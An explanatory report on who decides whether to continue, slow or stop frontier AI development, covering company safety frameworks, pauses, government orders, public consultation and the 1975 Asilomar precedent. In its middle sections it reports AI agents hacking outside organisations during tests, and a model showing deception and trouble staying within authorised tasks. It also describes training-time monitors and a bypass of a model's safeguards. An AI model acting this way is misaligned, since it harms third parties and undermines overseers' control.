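# Who Decides Whether to Continue Developing Advanced AI: Expert Deliberation and Public Consultation

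## What is being decided and the ways a public can be asked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. In July 2026, for example, it covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model the company was still testing. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, do nearly all of this work. Their executives choose what to train next and when, governments set some limits, and scientists advise and sometimes warn. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) that a few decision-makers still make many of the important choices, although the effects spread across society.

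Besides judging the risks, a society has to settle who decides whether to continue, slow or stop developing advanced AI, who advises them, and whether to ask the public first. Societies have faced similar questions over gene splicing and nuclear power, and have tried scientists' meetings, government inquiries, referendums and panels of ordinary citizens.

### Whether, how fast and under what rules

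People who argue about AI development tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether anyone should build more capable AI at all, how fast to build it if so, and under what rules. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

Rules are the easiest part of the decision to separate from the rest. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and send the reports to a board committee. The promises are voluntary, there are no penalties for breaking them, and the text does not specify who picks the auditors. The accord also does not limit the pace of development, so the companies could keep every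 promise and still build twice as fast.

"Whether" and "how fast" are harder to separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that AI development should continue, but more slowly than now. He thinks that stopping or pausing it is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, then hard bargaining with China over an international slowdown, and a slow resumption only if the bargaining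 fails.

Both men think development is going too fast, but they disagree about how much time safety research needs. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland expects safety research to need many years, far more than the American lead over China, so he thinks a slowdown in one country probably cannot be enough. But even Lifland's pause is a position on how fast to develop AI, because it would be temporary.

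In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would rise as safeguards improve, so the question of whether to continue developing advanced AI would come back at every threshold. They write that society must decide how far machines should surpass people, but they do not propose a procedure for deciding.

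A narrower question is whether anyone should develop and deploy an AI system in a particular setting. Bachmann and colleagues make this the first point for collective decision in any AI project. Their example of a system likely to be refused is "digital phrenology", a label for software said to read character from appearance. A country could ban such software without considering whether companies should train the next general-purpose model.

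### Words for slowing and stopping

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including those in law, medicine, engineering and military planning. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it exceeds humans at only one task.

American government documents now use the word differently. On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, is the existing legal definition of AI. It covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, including a program that recommends films. MeriTalk's *Trump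 Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Until the usage settles, an American who tells a pollster that he supports or opposes "super intelligence" may be thinking of a chatbot.

Four words for slowing and stopping also need fixing:

- Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. As The Business Times reports in *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei wants Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train the next ones for 60 to 90 days. The aim is to hold back recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.
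- A pause is a temporary stop to some defined kind of development. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it did safety and security work.
- A moratorium is a pause that a community agrees on or an authority imposes, with or without an end date. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and the colleagues complied.
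- A prohibition is a ban that stays until its stated conditions hold. The signatories of a 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, want one on superintelligence. One of their conditions is strong public buy-in: the public must support the development before it resumes.

Whether a measure is a pause or a slowdown depends on what exactly stops. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks. This is a pause for that model but at most a slight slowdown for the industry. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development but wants the US government to have the power to temporarily halt work on any model too powerful to contain easily. These positions are consistent, but "for a pause" and "against a pause" mean little until the speaker says what would be paused and who would order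 it.

The choice of word also affects who will sign. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requests American support for an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, points out that they asked only for the ability to slow down, not for a stop or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this explains much of the statement's success, since people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the signatories want to slow down. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

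### From being told to holding the decision

The standard account of how far a public can take part comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) drew on that programme, urban renewal and the anti-poverty agencies of the 1960s. She defined participation as a redistribution of power and ranked eight forms of it by how much citizens could change the outcome.

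She put manipulation and therapy at the bottom and did not count either as participation. Manipulation means putting residents on an advisory committee to win their support, and therapy means treating their complaint as a fault in the residents. Her example of therapy is a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent the child home. When he complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to classes on child care.

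The next three levels are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. People may be told about a decision, give their views, or even sit on a board where the other members can outvote them, but officials keep the right to decide. She reserved the term "citizen power" for the three levels above these: partnership, in which citizens can bargain with officials; delegated power, in which they hold most of the seats; and citizen control, in which they run the programme.

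Consultation ordinarily means asking people for their views while the decision stays with whoever asked. Arnstein accepted that this could be a legitimate step, but she called it a sham when used on its own, because nothing assures people that their views will count. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, residents demanded to know why they had not helped draft a request for federal money. The officials running the meeting told them that it was itself an example of participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on each item, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The residents went on to demand control of the programme.

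Consultation can also work, as one of her own cases shows. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to replace the lessons with new credit institutions. The residents had been given no power, but they knew something the planners did not, and the planners were willing to change the plan.

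Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and real programmes might show 150 rungs with blurred edges. Her cases also concern neighbourhoods, where it is fairly clear who is affected. This is less clear for AI, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in a hundred. No existing body could exercise "citizen control" on behalf of everyone the model affects.

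The ladder's other limit is that it measures only power and leaves out deliberation, which means weighing reasons and evidence together before reaching a judgement. Referendum voters rank near the top because they make the decision, yet many may vote without having heard the other side's case. A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence, discuss it and report. Organisers usually choose the members at random, with adjustments so that the group mirrors the population. A panel may deliberate for weeks and still only advise, which Arnstein would have placed no higher than placation. Power and deliberation both affect legitimacy, which gives people subject to a decision reason to accept it even if they disagree with it.

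### Why answering a poll differs from being consulted

Arnstein listed attitude surveys among the usual methods of consultation, along with neighbourhood meetings and public hearings. That was reasonable in her cases, because the surveys drew on anti-poverty funds and concerned programmes that were supposed to respond to what people wanted. Most polls about AI have no such link to a decision-maker. Newspapers, campaigns and research institutes commission them, and none of these can slow a training run.

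The people who answer also differ. Pollsters select respondents to represent the whole population, while people choose for themselves whether to answer an open consultation, and those with strong views or an organisation behind them are more likely to take part. A good poll is therefore better evidence of what the population thinks, but a consultation gives people more chance to be heard, since they can object to the question, offer reasons and supply facts, as the Denver residents did.

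Poll results also depend on what respondents know. Many surveys in the 1960s found that poor mothers most wanted tot-lots, small playgrounds for young children. Arnstein argued that most of the women answered "without knowing what their options were" and guessed that a small request had the best chance. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds much lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. People who say they want AI to slow down or speed up may also be answering without knowing their options if nobody has told them what a pause would halt, what its drawbacks would be or how it differs from a ban.

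### Five questions for any process

Five questions cover most of the differences between processes, whether the participants are scientists, voters or panel members.

1. Who set the question?
2. Who took part, and how did the organisers choose them?
3. What did the participants learn, and from whom?
4. Was stopping an allowed answer?
5. Who had to act on the result?

In one everyday case, residents at a Model Cities planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, spent an hour discussing where to put six tot-lots, which are small playgrounds for young children. The city had set the question and had already proposed putting four in the white district and two in the black one, although the neighbourhood was half black and half white. The residents' neighbours had elected them, which is a better basis than most consultations have, but nearly all of them were already going to three to five meetings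 a week. When several black representatives pointed out the imbalance, the city's official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs and available property. Most of the residents did not follow it, and they had no other source of information. Federal observers in the room could see that fairer and affordable layouts existed.

Stopping does not seem to have come up. The elected representatives spent the hour on where the playgrounds should go, and in Arnstein's account nobody asked whether the money should go to playgrounds at all. The city needed only their endorsement, and on paper they had examined a plan and approved it. The failure lay mostly in what they learned and from whom, and counting attendees or meetings would not have revealed it.

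The question about stopping also reveals a limit in one proposal for public input on AI. Kris Rose, who works at IBM and earlier worked on public engagement at Meta, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that companies are building the future without the people it is for. He lists a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, discussion panels in Utah and the forums that Meta ran with Stanford University, and he wants the public to set values and priorities while experts work out the means. But he also writes of the technology's "inevitable rise", and one of the benefits he expects from public input is wider adoption. Rose does want public input to change policy, which makes him very different from the officials on Arnstein's bottom rung. Still, a process that treats AI's rise as inevitable can ask people only how it should happen and under what rules.

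These questions became pressing in 2026 because the people building AI systems began to call for slower development. AI had begun to do part of the work of building better AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that by mid-September several heads of leading companies agreed on the need for a coordinated slowdown, while others in the industry objected. In a 30 November post quoted by NDTV Profit in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

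## How decisions to continue, hold back or stop are made now

For now the companies decide. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, the company assesses a new model under its published safety policy and reviews it internally before it goes to the executives and the board. Since autumn 2026 a few outside evaluators have observed part of this process from inside the companies. In the United States no government body has to give permission at any stage, although in June the federal government showed that it can force a released model offline.

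### Thresholds and reviews

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company lists dangerous abilities its models might develop and the protections each would require. A capability threshold is the point at which the company considers a model to have one of these abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release the model. Only the Critical level therefore affects whether development continues. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, judges how much risk remains and advises on whether a model is safe enough to release. The company's top executives can accept or reject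 the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The threshold that matters most for the pace of development concerns AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if automation has probably doubled the rate of AI progress.

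Doubling the pace of progress is harder than it sounds, because two years of growth must happen in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the pace has doubled when that increase happens in one year. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

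Anthropic itself judges whether its models meet this carefully defined threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its log of policy changes that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In the autumn METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. That is close to the wording of the threshold, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because METR looked at one kind of task and compared it with one earlier year, while the threshold concerns overall capability and a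 longer baseline.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops and the others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only where it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

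The argument is coherent, but Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. The change also removed a promise to stop that outsiders could have held the company to. An April revision added a statement that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could already do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz expects the company mostly to do what it believes is right. But he notes that it can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trusting Anthropic.

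OpenAI kept its framework, but in August 2026 the company dissolved the Preparedness team behind it, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an incident database entry, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### Who has the last word

Mowshowitz lists four parties at Anthropic that can veto big advances in capability: the chief executive, one other senior executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees may not directly own company stock. The trust's main power is over appointments, and Fortune, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), reports that it elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so people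 who bought Anthropic's stock in November have almost no say. The trust can also ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

OpenAI's executives make the decision under the framework, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation but also covers the commercial company. The Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was joining the committee, which Zico Kolter chairs.

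The attorneys general of California and Delaware have also influenced how OpenAI's directors may decide. They obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) think the most important is a rule that directors must consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. The rule is unusual but hard to enforce, because it governs the directors' reasons and outsiders mostly see only their decisions.

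Some activities can be stopped without an executive's decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors what models do during training and testing. If it detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

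### What outside evaluators can and cannot do

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has much the same access to a company as its employees. Amodei pledged in his September essay to admit embedded evaluators, and in October Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

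METR could estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models because Anthropic had invited it to see internal data and interview staff. Nobody outside could have made that estimate from published material. Neither company's terms give evaluators the power to stop a training run or block a release. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and then publish the findings, but it is up to others to act.

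### Four decisions to hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. It cited a leap in the model's ability to hack, and gave access to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. The evidence was mostly Anthropic's own, and the public learned of the restriction when the company announced the model. Outsiders could check only part of the reasoning. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

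The restriction lasted about two months for models of that class. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with added safeguards, and an executive called that launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Holding back Mythos Preview limited who could use it but did not slow the building of the next model.

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn did affect model development. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. OpenAI immediately paused research in which models could run code or reach the internet, then resumed it in stages. On 7 August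 it judged that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August. It said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote as "we" throughout and did not name any person or committee that had made the decision. It also would not say when the slowdown had begun or when normal work would resume, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing The Guardian.

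Anthropic decided differently after its own models broke into three organisations during tests. In August it temporarily stopped some cybersecurity tests and some high-risk training environments, according to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency citing Axios. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) covered the partial pause in early September. But Anthropic also maintained in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two companies with similar failures in the same weeks could thus reach different answers, and nobody was responsible for deciding which was right.

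In late September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. A spokesperson confirmed the pause to Axios and said training would resume only after additional security measures. Sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, many of them unknown to the public. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said on 30 November that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

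It is doubtful that the internal review had worked well before that. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a 29 September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the warnings had reached people with the power to act on them.

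The third case, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the simplest because OpenAI gave up a planned release. On 28 September the company halted the October rollout after its own researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The public learned of the decision the same day but did not get the test results. Sam Altman said on television the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

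Anthropic's delay, the latest of the four, moves the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei announced it on 30 November, saying that the aim was a higher standard of safety and that no specific incident had prompted it. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company has also paused general releases of new advanced models, and it will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones.

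Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by January. Anthropic has therefore set both the length of the delay and the test for ending it. Investors did not seem to object, as the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut.

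### What governments can stop

On the evening of 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching both models off for all customers. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the government's letter gave no details. It understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards, and it considered the flaw narrow and no worse than what other public models allowed.

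An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the legal basis was most likely a 2018 export control law, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never so broadly. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

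The federal government can therefore take a released model offline within hours. The order did not require Anthropic to stop any training, and outsiders could not judge whether it was justified. Anthropic objected to the method, writing that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process, set by statute and based on technical facts.

In August the White House agreed on a gentler procedure with the leading companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers may voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the review comes after the company has decided to train the model and paid for the training. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, including the Chinese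 models that worry US officials most.

The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public is useless if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually worries about too much regulation, attacked it as a licensing regime made in secret. These critics hold very different positions, which suggests that the secrecy is a real weakness and that the objections to it are not just partisan.

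In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that a civilian agency's work can be seen and questioned, unlike that of the national security services. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that she and Representative Jay Obernolte had circulated another draft, the Great American AI Act, in June, the same week that OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders sent the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a letter, which had no legal force, telling them to stop AI development.

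State laws go further than federal law, mostly by making company practices mandatory. GovAI notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both built on companies' own safety frameworks. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

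These duties require companies to disclose how they make decisions, but they leave the decisions to the companies and create no power to halt a training run. The duties may change little in practice for large developers. OpenAI (2026), for example, responded to California's law and the European Union's code of practice with a document explaining how its existing practices matched them.

### Five questions for the White House Accord

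The accord of 29 September came out of a lunch at the White House. President Trump signed it with Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk. Its four layers of control are each company's own monitoring, an internal check on that monitoring, an outside audit and a board committee. The monitoring is meant especially to catch cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and to keep models from breaking into other systems.

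Several of the executives had been calling for slower development, but the text, quoted at length in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, addressed how each company should check itself. It starts from the belief that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which assumes that the companies decide.

Besides the signatories, the lunch guests included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Vice President JD Vance, the Treasury secretary and the Speaker of the House, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump, Vance and the Speaker hold elected office, so the public had some representatives there. But AP names no local opponents of data centres among the guests, although the lunch also dealt with their opposition. Trump said that the executives had agreed to soften it by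 giving more money to local schools or cutting energy costs.

The executives knew far more than the public about their own models' failures, and thousands of incidents were still undisclosed. AP names no independent scientist among the participants. Researchers gave their views to reporters afterwards. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith and warned that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved.

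Stopping was not an allowed answer. That morning Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, Trump had already rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown earlier in the month on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

China did not offer a way round this refusal. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global rule-making. But a week before the lunch, the two governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said he had not wanted to cooperate with China, because the United States was ahead.

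Only the companies had to act on the result. According to AP, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over it, with an overseer he would name after consulting the industry. The text prescribes no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. AP adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. OpenAI, for example, already had a board committee on safety.

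The signatories disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated the job as done. The text gives some support to Amodei's view, since it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a law would make the audits compulsory but, like the accord, would not limit the pace of development.

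## Meetings of scientists on whether to go on with earlier technologies

Scientists have tried several times to decide among themselves whether to continue their work. Five cases since 1949 are well enough documented to compare: the hydrogen bomb, recombinant DNA, heritable genome editing, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and mirror-image bacteria. Recombinant DNA has had the most influence on later debates. When a new technology alarms people, they still call for "an Asilomar", after the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA.

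### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed, but Fredrickson was not neutral, since he had run the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and overseen its rules on this research. A student of Berg's described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that putting tumour genes into *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, might spread them to people, because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues, who were also worried, and postponed that step.

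Two years later the technique had become much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and a partner had joined two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers in the audience asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee and to publish their request. The Academy asked Berg to form one, and he met with a few colleagues he had chosen for one day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments.

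In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern was based on potential rather than demonstrated risk. The eleven signatories included Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, whose own results had started the alarm.

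The pause was voluntary and covered only part of the field, and a meeting was planned to reconsider it. Berg (2004), in an essay also called *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that scientists observed it universally. Fredrickson reports no breach and describes how Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent out a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments he had already begun. Others complied less graciously. Ephraim Anderson, who had long worked on plasmids in London, thought the letter had banned his research, because the journal *Nature* had dropped a word when printing it. He wrote in to say he wished the Americans had put their case "less pompously".

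### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The NIH paid most of the cost. Berg took suggestions but chose the guests himself. He invited about 150 people, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries, and nearly all were leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. Four lawyers also attended. One of them, Dworkin, estimates in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that scientists outnumbered people with any policy expertise by about 35 to one.

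Everyone knew the purpose was to decide whether to lift the pause and under what rules. Yet according to Dworkin, the participants spent most of the first three days showing slides and asking each other technical questions. When someone raised public policy from the floor, the chair ignored the question or put it off until Wednesday night. The only policy point speakers repeated was that they must avoid outside control.

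Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, declined to attend the conference and sent an open letter demanding that the pause continue until the public had a say. Its signatories included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. Participants received copies on the third morning, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and the participants did not consider the possible effects of deliberately releasing engineered organisms outdoors.

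The lawyers finally spoke on Wednesday night. Dworkin told the scientists that courts might hold them liable if their work injured anyone, a point any lawyer would have thought obvious but one that frightened the audience. He had also advised them to err on the side of regulating themselves too strictly if they wanted to keep others from regulating them. Several of those who drafted the conference statement that night told him the next day that the legal session had strongly influenced it.

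The participants received the draft, about 2,500 words long, at 8:30 on Thursday morning and had to finish by noon. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist on the organising committee, forced an early vote on whether to end the pause and let work proceed with safeguards, and a large majority raised their hands. Participants then proposed amendments faster than Dworkin could write them down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the group, and Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording. In the final show of hands, only four or five people voted against the text, including Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Watson and Cohen had signed the 1974 letter, and Watson now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions.

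### Containment matched to risk

Scientists at the Asilomar conference disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA research was, and nobody had the data to settle the question. They found a rule that people could accept without agreeing on the danger. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, recommended that researchers estimate the risk of each experiment and match the containment to that risk, starting with strict containment and loosening it as knowledge improved.

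Physical containment relied on equipment and laboratory design. Biological containment relied on bacteria, and carriers for the new DNA, that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The statement set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they passed through airlocks, showered on the way out, and filtered or burned the exhaust air.

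A researcher who joined DNA from two bacteria that already swap genes in nature could work at the lowest level. One who put random pieces of mammalian DNA into bacteria needed the third level and a weakened host, because such DNA might contain viruses that infect people. After identifying what a piece contained, the researcher could move it to less strict conditions. The pause effectively continued for a few experiments, as the participants agreed that nobody should yet copy DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

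The day after the conference, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the second biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and at the third, researchers had to confirm safety by feeding the organisms to animals. The NIH funded the vast majority of such research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the rules, which gave a voluntary agreement some force. The NIH did not substantially relax the guidelines until the end of 1978.

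### Public policy, made in private

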